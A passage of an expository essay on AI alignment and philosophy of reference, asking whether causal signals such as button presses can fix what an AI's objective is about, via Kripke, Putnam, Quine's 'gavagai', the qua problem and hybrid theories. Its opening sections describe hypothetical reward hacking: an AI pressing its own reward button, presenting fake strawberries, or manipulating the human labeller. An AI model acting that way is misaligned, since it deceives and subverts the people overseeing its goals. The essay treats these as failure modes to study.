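# What an AI objective refers to: whether causal signals suffice or a type constraint is needed

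## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An AI system's objective is the outcome that its makers build or train it to bring about. Makers often convey the objective through a signal. A signal is an observed quantity, such as a reward, a label or a button press, that the intended thing normally causes. The objective's referent is the thing or kind of thing that it is about. Can the causal link between the intended thing and the signal settle the referent, or must something also specify what kind of thing the makers mean? This question arises in research on AI alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Philosophers of language have debated a similar question about words since the 1970s.

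Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the question with an example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page on the wiki Arbital. An AI has the task "Make there be a strawberry on the pedestal in front of your webcam." Nobody gives it a definition of a strawberry. Instead, User1 picks objects, some of them strawberries, and puts them in front of the webcam, and User2 presses a button when she sees something on the pedestal that looks like a strawberry. Each press labels the scene as a positive instance. After training, the AI will produce its own objects, and its makers want those to be actual strawberries.

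The button press comes at the end of a long causal chain. A farm grows the strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, where it sits, and User2 sees it, classifies it as a strawberry and moves her hand. All of these cause the press, so "whatever causes the signal" fits half a dozen things. Depth ambiguity is uncertainty about which link in the chain the makers mean. It starts to matter once the AI can act. If the objective is about the berry, the AI has to get a berry. If it is about User2's belief, a realistic plastic strawberry works just as well. If it is about the press, Yudkowsky imagines a small robot that sprouts legs, runs over and pushes the button itself. The button is pressed in all three cases. Adding a third person with an override button only lengthens the chain, because the AI can model and manipulate her too.

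Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, drew a coarser distinction, between goals about a pattern of pixels and goals about something that causes the pixels. An AI with the first kind of goal could satisfy it by holding a picture up to its own webcam. Defining the objective in terms of the world instead of the pixels still leaves much of the depth ambiguity, because User2's belief and the button are also in the world.

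Even with the link fixed at the object on the pedestal, several descriptions of that object can fit the labels. A strawberry is also a fruit, a red thing and a product of a strawberry farm, and all four descriptions fit if every positive case was a farmed strawberry and every negative case was a shoe or a scarf. Kind ambiguity is uncertainty about which kind or property at one link the makers mean. Better negative cases reduce it, but somebody has to think of them. For example, a red ball on the pedestal, with no press, rules out "red thing".

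The two ambiguities can overlap. Yudkowsky worries that an AI's concept of the object on the pedestal could become so complicated that it effectively contains a model of User2's psychology. Such a concept nominally describes a kind of object, but it covers whatever would fool her.

Reference is determinate when one candidate fits the reference-fixing facts better than any rival. Both ambiguities could make reference indeterminate, and training a learner only to predict the labels can also push it towards the button as the referent.

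### The causal theory of reference

Until about 1970, the standard account of names was the descriptive one, on which a name refers to whatever satisfies the description, or most of a cluster of descriptions, that the speaker associates with it. Kripke argued against this account in *Naming and Necessity*, using cases of ignorance and cases of error.

People often refer by name to someone they know too little about to describe uniquely. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" cannot distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann by description, but still refers to Feynman when using his name. People can also refer to someone they have false beliefs about. Kripke imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen the proof of the incompleteness of arithmetic from a man called Schmidt. Most people know Gödel only as the person who proved this result, so in Kripke's story the descriptive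 account implies that they refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought this was plainly wrong. Real cases are also easy to find. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms, and they still refer to him even if, as Kripke had heard, Dedekind discovered those axioms first.

On the causal theory of reference, a name's history, rather than a description, determines what it refers to. Kripke's rough version begins with a "baptism", at which someone names an object by pointing at it or describing it. On Kripke's telling, Leverrier could name Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet that disturbed the orbits of certain others. After the baptism, the name passes from speaker to speaker, and each new speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark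 has broken the chain. Reference depends on the actual chain, even if the speaker misremembers it. If a speaker got "Cicero" from people who were talking about the Roman orator, he still refers to the orator, even if he thinks he got the name from an acquaintance who uses it for a German spy.

The causal theory is attractive to anyone who wants to give an AI an objective. If contact with a thing is enough to fix reference, the designer need not supply a correct description of strawberries, which hardly anyone has. But Kripke claimed less than the theory's reputation suggests. He offered "a better picture" rather than a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and he said that not every causal chain fixes reference. A chain may run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to him. Kripke's picture also assumes that the listener intends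 to keep the reference fixed, as a human listener does, and a system at the start of training may have no such intention.

Hilary Putnam extended the approach from names to kinds of stuff. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) has a speaker point to a glass and say "this liquid is called water". Something is then water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided the glass holds what the community usually calls water. Scientists have to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, and this may take centuries. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart, and a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have matched in every thought and feeling. Putnam held that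 "water" nonetheless applied to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so the difference in what the word applied to had to come from what each community was in contact with.

Other people can also help determine what a speaker's word refers to. Putnam said that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, but he still thought his word "elm" applied to elms. Most speakers rely on a few who can tell the trees apart, which Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, called the division of linguistic labour.

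In Putnam's naming ceremony, the speaker points at a sample and refers to it as *this liquid*. Putnam lets the speaker drop the noun only where the context makes it clear. If neither the noun nor the context specified a liquid, the same gesture might name the glass, drinks in general, or transparent things. The qua problem ("qua" is Latin for "as") is the problem of explaining what makes a term name its sample as one kind of thing and not another.

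Later causal theorists gave up the idea that a single baptism fixes a name's reference. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, describes a name as "multiply grounded" because speakers encounter its bearer repeatedly, and each encounter can tie the name to the bearer again. Devitt introduced this idea to handle confusions in the causal network and changes of reference over time, but it also suits machine learning better than a single baptism does, since a training set contains many encounters with many samples.

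Ostertag (2025) reports that some form of externalism about reference has seemed inevitable to many since Kripke. Externalism is the view that facts outside the speaker's head help to fix reference. Sawyer, a philosopher quoted in the New Statesman (2025), goes further and says, "We're all externalists now." But Raatikainen notes in *Theories of Reference* that several prominent philosophers have defended the descriptive account with new sorts of description, including descriptions that mention causes. He also doubts whether the parties share an understanding of what they are arguing about. Externalism is a weaker claim than the causal theory, since one can accept that outside facts help to fix reference and still deny that causal facts do it alone.

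All of this applies to more than words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reference treats it as a relation between objects and representations such as names, mental states and pictures. Whether an AI system's internal states belong on that list is debatable, but the question makes sense.

### Sortals, latent variables and world-models

A sortal is a term, such as "cat", that says what kind of thing something is, and so how to count such things and how to tell when one has met the same one again. Gottlob Frege used a pack of cards to show why counting needs such a term. If someone points at the pack and asks "how many?", the question has no definite answer until he specifies packs (one) or cards (fifty-two). Adding "red" doesn't help, because it supplies no unit to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* calls the notion vague and ambiguous, and notes that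 some philosophers tie it to counting, others to identity, persistence or essence. A term can let us identify a thing without letting us count such things. David Wiggins observed that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so one can identify the crown on his head even though there is no definite answer to how many he is wearing.

Words for stuff, such as "gold" and "coffee", are not sortals by most accounts. Putnam's "liquid" also narrows down what is in the glass without giving a way to count it. It is therefore useful to have a wider term, "type constraint", for any restriction on the kind of thing a referent may be, added to the causal link. Sortals supply one kind of type constraint. Another is "a physical object on the pedestal", which would exclude User2's belief and the button press but leave strawberry, fruit and red thing as candidates.

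Machine learning researchers treat the same subject using variables. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is inferred from observations rather than observed directly. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, Yudkowsky sketches an untested toy problem of this kind, with an apricot on a plate in place of the strawberry. Variables $E_1, \dots, E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a camera image $S$ and a reward $R$, both of which depend on the environment. During training, a limit on the agent's actions keeps $E_{m+1}, \dots, E_n$ at zero, and under that condition $R = E_1$, so the reward tracks the apricot perfectly. When the limit is later removed, some of the variables held at zero can change, and certain settings of them yield reward without an apricot, more easily than apricots do.

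A world-model is a system's internal model of its environment, including the variables it uses to describe things. People's goals concern variables in their own world-models, and an AI's world-model may not have matching ones. It might describe a room in terms of particles and fields, with no variable for the fruit in it. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a small version of this problem. The game is a simple world made of a grid of cells, a glider is a pattern that moves across the grid, and the task is to pick out gliders inside a model of the game. ARC expects the method to carry over to picking out "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory. On this approach, an objective refers to structure that the model already contains, and the hard part is pointing to it.

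### Three questions under one name

*The Pointers Problem*, a post clarifying an argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, says the argument confuses people partly because it touches several related issues and different people treat different ones as the main issue. At least three questions need separate names here.

The *reference question* is what makes an objective refer to what it does. Philosophers call the study of this question metasemantics. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies it to AI systems and asks which mechanism for fixing content suits them best. The book concedes that there is little agreement on how to choose between such mechanisms, or even on whether the choice needs an explicit theory.

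The *inference question* is what a learner can work out from the signal. The reference question can have a determinate answer even when the learner can't work out what it is. If Putnam is right, "water" on Earth in 1750 referred determinately to H2O, although no speaker then could have told H2O from XYZ.

The *pursuit question* is what a trained system goes on to bring about. Yudkowsky's toy problem separates it from inference. He wants a way to identify $E_1$ uniquely while the agent is passive, and also an agent that keeps optimising $E_1$ once it has the power to break the link between apricot and reward. An agent could meet the first requirement and fail the second if it knew which variable its makers had in mind but pursued $R$ anyway. The toy problem doesn't raise the reference question because Yudkowsky stipulates that $E_1$ is the goal, but outside a toy problem something has to make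 that true.

The pursuit question has its own difficulty because behaviour alone underdetermines a system's goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) repeats a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour: a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does, since every action then scores equally well. The paper concludes that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed at all depends, in nearly all cases, on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. One can resist that conclusion, for instance by looking inside the system or intervening on it, and still accept that "it pursues the button" is an interpretation of what the system does.

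### Three things called a type constraint

"Type constraint" needs the same treatment, because a restriction on kinds can come from the designer, from the learner or from the world.

On the most literal reading of "type constraint", a designer can specify the target's category, such as physical object or piece of fruit, in whatever language the system uses for its goals. But "physical object" must also connect to something in the system's world-model, so the question of what "strawberry" refers to comes up again for the category.

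A learner can also be biased towards some kinds over others without anyone stating a category. Yudkowsky considers an algorithm that looks for a simple, direct relation between what is on the pedestal and the observed labels, and is forbidden to route that relation through its model of User2. Such a system would settle on berries because of how it learns. He doubts that the restriction would hold as the system grew more capable, since the forbidden concept predicts the labels better and might return in another form, but he does not think the problem is hopeless.

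Or the division may already exist in the world. H2O and XYZ differed in 1750, when no one had stated the difference or classified things by it. If things already fall into kinds, contact with a sample might be enough to pick out its kind.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this last case. A hybrid theory holds that reference needs both a causal link and a description of the kind meant. Suppose "water" refers to what it does because of speakers' contact with samples and nature's own division between liquids. A causal theorist will say that causal contact was enough, since nobody had to add anything, while someone who counts nature's division as a type constraint will say it was not. They may still agree on every fact of the case. Whether a *designer* has to state a category is a separate question that affects how to build the system, and showing that the causal theorist is right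 about water would not answer it.

The answer may well also depend on whether the question is what fixes a referent, what a learner can infer, or what a system will keep pursuing. A division in the world could have fixed what "water" referred to in 1750 even if a learner could not have inferred it, because every available sample looked, tasted and poured the same. A learner's bias could lead it to guess "strawberry" correctly from a few button presses, but this would not show that the presses had made strawberries the referent, or that the system would keep fetching them once it could reach the button.

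## Arguments that causal contact leaves the kind open

In Putnam's naming ceremony, the speaker pointed at a glass and used the noun "liquid". Many philosophers think he needed the noun, or a substitute for it, because anyone in causal contact with one thing, such as the rabbit in the best-known example, is also in contact with several others in the same place.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist working on a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist later tries the word out and finds that people assent to "Gavagai?" when an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?", so he writes down "rabbit" as the translation.

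Quine argued that the same record fits several other translations. The word might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as a leg still attached to a rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief temporal segments of a rabbit. It might also name the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or the universal *rabbithood*. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the rest, so people's assent and dissent fit every translation. More pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at a part of it and a stage of it. Better negative cases don't help either, because no scene contains a rabbit stage without a rabbit.

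Quine held that even questions about identity or number can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because the linguist can always compensate elsewhere in the translation. The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to rule out "rabbit part", since the ear and the foot are different parts. But he has to know which local expression means "the same as". If he translates that expression as "part of the same rabbit as", the answer is also yes if "gavagai" means "rabbit part".

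Whether this threatens the causal theory depends on which facts about speakers count. Quine counted only their dispositions to assent and dissent. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, agrees that these dispositions are too meagre to determine reference, but objects that Quine never justifies the restriction. A causal theorist can appeal to further facts, such as what the first user of the word was looking at and how the word reached later speakers. Quine did not show that those facts leave reference open. His alternative candidates for what "rabbit" refers to are still a difficulty for the causal theorist, though, because a person who sees a rabbit is also in causal contact with a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part.

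The restriction that Devitt rejects for people may accurately describe some AI training. User2's button presses record only assent and dissent to scenes, so a learner with only scenes and presses to go on is in the linguist's position. This is often harmless, since putting a strawberry stage on a pedestal also puts a strawberry there. The difference would matter for an objective that involves keeping one particular thing. A system tasked with making sure that cat stages kept occurring in the house could replace the family's cat with another one and still succeed.

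### One naming of a cat

Causal theorists face their own version of the difficulty, which Kim Sterelny named the qua problem in a 1983 article on natural kind terms. Papic (2024) reports in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* that Sterelny raised it at three points. A single act of naming can illustrate all three. Suppose that a woman sees an orange cat peering round a corner and says "I dub this 'nana'."

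*Property or individual?* The woman may have given this animal a name, or she may have introduced a word for a kind of thing, using this animal as the sample. Her causal contact with the cat is the same in both cases. An English speaker could tell which she had done from a capital letter or an "a" before the word, but those are conventions of English, not part of the causal contact.

Even if the woman has named an individual, causal contact doesn't settle which one. Light reached her from the cat's head and one shoulder for a few seconds. She was in contact with the whole cat, the visible part, a few-second slice of the cat's life, and the cat minus its hair. Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, adds another candidate, the cat together with a bubble of air around it. Further encounters give evidence against some of these candidates. If she says "nana" again next week with the tail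 in view, that counts against the slice and the head, but not against the cat minus its hair, which is there whenever the cat is.

*Which property?* Suppose instead that "nana" is a kind word. The sample is a cat, a feline, a mammal and a vertebrate, and it is also orange, soft and somebody's pet. Calling a black cat "nana" would rule out "orange thing", but calling more cats "nana" would never rule out "mammal", since every cat is one. The woman could rule it out by refusing to call a dog "nana". A causal theorist then has to explain why refusals count, because on the causal theory a word gets its referent from the things people apply it to.

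These are all forms of kind ambiguity, in which the word is assumed to be about something at the cat's end of the causal chain. Papic treats depth ambiguity as a further difficulty, since light waves and a retinal image also helped cause the woman's perception, and the word could be about those instead. The qua problem is closely related to the disjunction problem in theories of mental content, which is the problem of explaining why a thought triggered by both cats and badly seen dogs is not about cats-or-dogs.

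Devitt thinks causal facts can at least rule out dogs as what "cat" refers to. He admits that "cat" stands in some causal relation to almost everything, including dogs, but argues that reference helps to explain what people do. A woman who thinks "I love that cat" strokes Nana, a cat, and not Fido, a dog, and reading her thought as one about dogs would leave this unexplained. This is a good reason to read her thought as about cats rather than dogs, but a poor reason to read it as about cats rather than mammals, since Nana is also a mammal. Devitt lists the qua problem among the difficulties he leaves unresolved, and doubts that historical-causal theories alone can solve it. Max Deutsch has argued that the problem is illusory, but according to Papic it has led many philosophers to give up on a purely causal account of how words first get their referents.

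### Adding a category

In 1983 Sterelny proposed two extra requirements for introducing a kind word. The speaker must have in mind some of the kind's causal powers, such as a cat's ability to catch mice, and must be able to recognise members of the kind reliably. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, finds the first requirement mysterious, because a cat has powers both as a cat and as an animal, and the speaker would already have to know which were relevant. Against the second she cites Richard Miller, who pointed out that somebody who can reliably spot kangaroos can also spot hopping marsupials, speedy herbivores and tourist attractions. The ability to recognise kangaroos therefore doesn't determine which of these classes the word refers to.

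Devitt and Sterelny then explored a hybrid theory in *Language and Reality* (1987). On this theory, the person doing the naming must think of the cause of her experience under a general category such as "animal" or "material object". The naming works like this:

1. She perceives something. The causes of her perception supply the candidates, which include Nana, Nana's head, Nana's colour and the kinds to which Nana belongs.
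2. She thinks of the cause as an animal, perhaps without noticing that she does.
3. Candidates that are not animals drop out. If nothing is left, she has named nothing.
4. The remaining candidate is the referent. Other people can pick up the word from her without associating the right category with it.

The category need not single out the referent by itself. Billions of things are animals, including the dog next door, so "an animal" would be useless as an identifying description. But the woman did not see the dog, and the other things she did see, such as a head and a patch of orange, are not animals. Contact and category each leave many candidates, but only Nana fits both. The hybrid theory therefore requires a speaker to know much less than the old descriptive account did, because she doesn't have to know anything that is true of Nana alone.

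For a word that names a kind, the category has to be a category of kinds. In Papic's example, a speaker intends to name a species of animal, which rules out softness, orangeness and being a carnivore. Intending only to name a "kind of animal" would not rule out feline, mammal or vertebrate, so she needs some idea of how broad a kind she means.

Amie Thomasson defends a similar theory in *Ordinary Objects* (2007). Jutronić, who relies on an account by Andrea Sauchelli, explains it with the name of the painter Hokusai. The people who named him implicitly intended the name for a human being, and this intention sets conditions for applying it. Causal contact again comes first and supplies the baby, his nose and a slice of his life as candidates. The namers' intention then restricts the name to a human being, and only the baby qualifies. The category is thus a condition on what the name can apply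 to, whereas for Devitt and Sterelny it comes in through how the namer thinks of what she sees. "Human being" is also a sortal, so the baby and the old man he became count as one bearer of the name.

The demand for a sortal goes back at least to Peter Geach in 1954. According to Papic, Geach held that someone who names Nixon by pointing must use the name for "that man", so that hearers don't think of a nose or a time-slice. Papic says that Kripke knew of this view and dismissed it.

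### When the speaker has the category wrong

Causal theories became popular partly because they explain how people can refer to things they are badly mistaken about. A theory that requires a correct category loses some of this advantage. Papic mentions a fanciful case in which kangaroos turn out to be angels. If the people who introduced "kangaroo" were thinking of a kind of animal, then on the hybrid theory the word has never referred to anything, because nothing they saw fitted the category. Deutsch finds it plausible that they would have named the creatures anyway, though philosophers disagree about this. In a more ordinary case, a person could introduce the word "platypus" while believing that platypuses are not mammals, and it would be strange to say that she had failed to name them.

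Devitt and Sterelny reply to many such mistakes by saying that only the people who introduce a word need the right category. Most speakers once thought that whales were fish, but they still referred to whales because they had borrowed the word from others. This reply works however narrow the category is. But it doesn't cover mistakes by the people who introduced the word, and the sailors who had seen whales may well have thought of them as fish. Devitt and Sterelny themselves worried about the word "light" because, as Papic explains, whoever introduced it probably had in mind something quite unlike light as physicists now describe it.

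A hybrid theorist can instead say that the first speakers were relying on a broader category than the one they would have mentioned. Sailors who called whales fish also thought of them as animals, and "animal" was correct. With a broad enough category, a naming can survive almost any mistake, but a broader category also excludes fewer candidates. This is how it works out for the woman and the cat:

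| Category she has in mind | Candidates it leaves | A mistake that would spoil the naming |
|---|---|---|
| physical object | Nana, Nana's head, Nana without her hair | Nana was a hologram |
| animal | Nana, perhaps also Nana without her hair | Nana was a robot |
| kind of animal | cat, feline, mammal, vertebrate | Nana was a robot |
| species of animal | cat | Nana was a robot, or a cross between two species |

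Even with "physical object" she could be wrong, since Kripke's view seems to allow that cats might turn out not to be material beings. Using "thing" would avoid that error, but it wouldn't exclude anything.

A hybrid theorist has to accept that some namings fail, but this is less embarrassing than the angel case suggests. A hunter might see a dark shape at dusk, take it for an animal and call it "Bruno", when the shape is only the shadow of a bush. It seems wrong to say that he has named the shadow, even though he saw it, and the hybrid theory explains why he has not. In the kangaroo case the naming seems to succeed despite the mistake, perhaps because we imagine the first speakers caring more about the creatures in front of them than about what sort of creatures they were. The hybrid theorist could also reply that a speaker can believe that kangaroos are animals without making this a condition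 of the name, and that a naming fails only when a condition is false. This reply works for narrow categories as well as broad ones, but it depends on there being a fact about which of a speaker's beliefs are conditions. It therefore faces Jutronić's complaint about Thomasson's version, that nobody has said exactly what the namers implicitly intend.

A designer who states a category for an AI's objective faces the same trade-off. "Physical object on the pedestal" would still apply if the designer were wrong about almost anything to do with strawberries, but it does not settle which kind is meant. "Berry" is narrower, but botanists do not class strawberries as berries, so a system that used the botanical definition would exclude every strawberry.

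### What the category itself refers to

If "cat" refers to cats partly because someone had the category "animal" in mind, something must make that thought refer to animals. Papic notes that Devitt and Sterelny anticipated this problem. They said descriptive theories "pass the referential buck" because they explain the reference of one expression by the reference of others. They concluded that some basic expressions must get their referents without any description, but did not say how those expressions would avoid the qua problem.

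Martin Kusch turned this into an objection in 2006, using a sceptical argument from a later book of Kripke's, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

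A sceptic about meaning points out that every sum a person has ever done fits both addition and some other function, and asks what makes it true that he meant addition. *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas 2018) describes how Kusch applied this argument to names. The sceptic proposes that "Kripke" refers to Kripnam, who is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam afterwards. A causal theorist answers that Putnam had nothing to do with the baptism. But the part of Kripke that was present there is also part of Kripnam, so the theorist adds that names refer to individuals. The sceptic replies that "individual" may mean *quindividual*, a word that also covers things made of the time-slices of two people. On Kusch's view, the causal theorist needs a category to answer the qua problem, but the sceptic can reinterpret the word for any category the theorist adds.

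Putnam made a similar argument against causal theorists in the 1970s. If someone says that causation ties "cat" to cats, the word "causes" needs a referent too, so the causal theory is just more theory to interpret. Devitt answers that causation itself ties the word to cats, whatever words a theorist uses to describe it. A hybrid theorist can borrow part of this answer. The woman's category helps fix what her word refers to because she has it in mind, whether or not any philosopher has a word for it. But the sceptic can also ask what ties her thought "animal" to animals. If it is a causal relation, the qua problem arises for that relation, since every animal she has met was also a living thing and a physical object.

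Douglas answers the sceptic differently. Members of any community accept what a speaker says under certain conditions, which he calls assertability conditions, and these constrain how everyone talks. He argues that they result from the same causal history of use that connects a word to its referent. For example, English speakers would not accept a use of "individual" for something that starts as Kripke and ends as Putnam. The words someone thinks in during a baptism come from the community and are subject to its constraints, so the sceptic is not free to reinterpret them.

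Jutronić objects that this explains how people borrow words, not how anyone first fixes a referent. If the past use of "individual" constrains the woman's thought, something must have settled what the first users of "individual" were talking about. Quine's rabbit example suggests another difficulty, because assertability conditions are much like his record of assent and dissent, extended to a whole community. They rule out using "tiger" for aardvarks, because people would object. But nobody would object to a speaker who secretly used "rabbit" to talk about rabbit stages, as long as he adjusted the rest of his vocabulary to match. Douglas does not claim that assertability conditions make "individual" mean one definite thing.

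His answer is therefore strongest for fairly narrow categories in everyday use, such as "fruit" and "animal". People correct each other's use of these words, so they would soon correct someone whose category was really "fruit or red ball". His answer is weaker for "physical object", because people seldom correct each other's use of that term, and ordinary agreement does least to rule out the candidates it should exclude, such as stages and oddly assembled objects.

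A narrow category also lets the hybrid theorist postpone the problem once or twice more, by explaining "fruit" using "plant" and "part". Papic counts any such explanation as a failure, because she wants an account of how representations get their content in the first place, and this one starts from thoughts that already have content. Her objection is fair against the hybrid theory as a complete account of reference, but it is less damaging if the question is how a new word gets its referent among people who already have other words, which is how most naming happens.

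Hardly any category is more general than "physical object", so the explanation has to end there or close by. The natural suggestion is that human perception supplies a few basic categories that need no further category to fix them. Convincing examples are hard to find. In 1990 Sterelny found the qua problem even in the concept *red*, since someone who acquires it could be picking up a colour, one shade of the colour, or a level of light intensity. He and Devitt were later drawn to the idea that the biological function of perceptual states might settle such cases. Jutronić reports that Devitt wondered in 2002 whether it had been a mistake to struggle so long with the qua problem, and wrote that "perhaps the problem is more for psychology than philosophy". If he is right, and the explanation ends in how humans happen to perceive things, then a designer can't assume that it ends in the same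 place for an AI system, which may divide up what it observes differently.

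## Arguments that causal facts can settle the kind

Some philosophers think that an explanation of reference need not ultimately rest on human perception, because causal facts, or divisions in nature, already favour one kind over others as the referent. If they are right, a designer could convey "strawberry" to an AI through samples alone, and it would matter less whether the AI divided up its observations as people do.

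### Hot acid and an elephant

When someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks, the heat broke it and the acidity did not. Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that this ordinary feature of causes is enough to dispose of the qua problem for words that name kinds. As Papic presents it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cause brings about its effect in virtue of some of its properties and not others.
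2. An act of naming is an effect like any other. Adam, walking through a forest, sees a large strange creature and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". The creature caused him to say it.
3. The creature did so in virtue of being an elephant, and not in virtue of being a mammal, or grey, or loud.
4. The new word refers to the property in virtue of which the creature caused the naming, so "elephant" refers to elephants.

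Deutsch grants that Adam must want to name something, since otherwise he would say nothing. But he holds that no particular description in Adam's mind helps determine what the word refers to. The beaker example comes from Richard Miller, who used it in 1992 to argue that contact with a kind gives people an ability to recognise its members, and that this kind alone is causally responsible for the ability. Deutsch keeps Miller's point about causes without the one about recognition.

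Deutsch does not say how to tell which properties a cause acts through. Papic supplies a test of the sort that the authors he cites discuss. Suppose that an event $c$, which has property $F$, causes an event $e$, which has property $G$. Then:

- $F$ is causally relevant if, had $c$ not been $F$, $e$ would not have been $G$.
- $F$ is causally irrelevant if, had $c$ not been $F$, $e$ would still have been $G$.

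A cold liquid would have left the beaker whole, and a hot liquid without acid would have broken it, so the liquid's heat is relevant and its acidity is not. Deutsch can reason the same way about Adam. If the creature had not been an elephant, Adam would not have spoken as he did, but he still would have if it had been a quiet elephant.

Papic's main objection is that a test of this kind yields a list of properties, while Deutsch needs exactly one. The beaker also broke because of its shape and the thickness of its glass, which is no problem because a breakage doesn't have to be about any of its causes. But a word has to be about one particular thing, and Adam's naming depended on many conditions. He would have said nothing if he had not perceived the creature, if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe, or if he had not intended to name something.

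Deutsch could try to shorten the list by counting only properties of the sample, which would exclude Adam's eyesight and his intention. Papic replies that a causal theorist has not yet explained what makes the elephant the sample, and that its size and location would still count because they are properties of the sample too. Deutsch also cannot appeal to the difference between an event's cause and its background conditions, because most philosophers think that difference depends on the interests of the person asking. For example, people say that a fallen candle caused a house fire and that the oxygen in the room was only a condition.

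Adam's intentions also affect which properties pass the test. Suppose he had resolved that morning to call the next animal he met an "elephant", whatever it was. He would then have given a mouse the same name had he met one, so being an elephant was not causally relevant. Papic suggests that once intentions matter this much, one might as well let their content settle the referent and adopt a hybrid theory.

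This last step is weaker than the rest of her case. A photograph exists only because somebody meant to take one, but it is a photograph of whoever stood in front of the lens. Similarly, Deutsch can accept that Adam's intention helped cause the naming but deny that its content determines what he named.

The point about uniqueness is harder to answer, and it is worse for Deutsch than Papic's examples suggest. "Mammal" is a more serious rival than size or location, which Deutsch might dismiss because nobody would take "elephant" for a word about either. If Adam would have kept quiet about anything except an elephant, he would have kept quiet had the creature not been a mammal, so being a mammal passes the test too. Being an elephant may also fail the test, because Adam would probably have said the same thing in front of a mammoth.

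### Contrasts and interventions

The mammoth case shows that the test leaves unclear what the creature would have been instead of an elephant. Contrastive accounts of causation, such as the one Jonathan Schaffer proposed in 2005, build the alternative into the causal claim, so that one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Suppose Adam knows mice and horses well. He introduced a new word because the creature was an elephant rather than a mouse, but also because it was large rather than small. Whether it was an elephant or a horse also made a difference, but its being a mammal did not, since horses are mammals too. Whether it was an elephant or a mammoth made no difference.

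A contrastive account can separate "elephant" from "mammal" if something selects the contrasts. If Adam's thoughts select them, because he means this species as opposed to others, the account is a hybrid theory in different words. If his surroundings select them, the account stays causal, but the meaning of his word depends on which other animals happened to live in the forest. In AI training, negative cases such as cherries and tomatoes can supply the contrasts without anyone stating the kind.

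Interventionist accounts test for causes by considering what would happen if someone changed one property and left everything else alone. An elephant cannot stop being a mammal and remain an elephant, but one can replace it with a horse and see that being a mammal was not enough to make Adam speak. Replacing it with a lifelike robot creates a problem for Deutsch, because Adam would say exactly the same thing, whereas he would say nothing about a real elephant in complete darkness. These interventions suggest that he was responding to the look of an elephant. That answer is clear but wrong, because a robot that looks like an elephant is not an elephant.

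Neither account rescues Deutsch's argument as it stands, and a better general definition of causation may not help either, because even a perfect one could leave Adam's naming with a long list of causes. In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther offer a definition that they say covers more cases than counterfactual tests do, and *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025) presents counterexamples to it. That dispute is about which events cause which. Simple counterfactual tests notoriously fail in cases like two snipers hitting the same target at once, but Papic had already set those cases aside.

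### One property that explains the others

A causal theorist can concede that many properties of a sample help to cause a naming, and then ask how those properties are related. Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020) argue in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory* that kinds typically have core properties that unify them, which they call *super-explanatory*. Mallozzi (2018) explains in *Putting Modal Metaphysics First* that, for natural kinds, such a property causes the many properties and behaviours that members of the kind typically share.

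Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains why gold is yellow, dense and soft, why it doesn't rust, and why these properties occur together. The explanation doesn't run the other way, since being yellow doesn't make anything dense. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, uses this asymmetry to defend a purely causal theory. When someone holds up a nugget and names its kind, its colour and weight both prompt her to speak. The word refers to the property that explains both, which Reinikainen calls the causal anchor of the naming, even if she has never heard of protons.

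This proposal rules out several rival referents. Fool's gold has a similar colour but a different composition, so the word does not apply to it. Being a metal explains why the nugget is shiny but not why it is yellow. The proposal also removes some depth ambiguity, because the light travelling from the nugget to her eye helped cause the naming but does not explain why the nugget is heavy.

According to Reinikainen, a cat's super-explanatory property combines its genome, its ancestry and the conditions in which it grew up, which together explain why it has whiskers and hunts. If cats turned out to be demons, "cat" would still refer to them, and some demonic property would take the place of the genome.

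A reviewer of Reinikainen's article asked why the word should not refer to mammals instead, since being a mammal also explains a good deal about a cat. He answers by comparing how much each property explains of what the speaker can perceive. Let $A$ be all the perceivable properties of the cat, and let $C$, $F$ and $M$ be the ones that its being a cat, a feline and a mammal explain. Then

$$M \subset F \subset C \subseteq A$$

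and only being a cat explains the vast majority of $A$. To name a broader group by purely causal means, a speaker would have to point at a range of species, so that only membership of the broader group explained what she saw.

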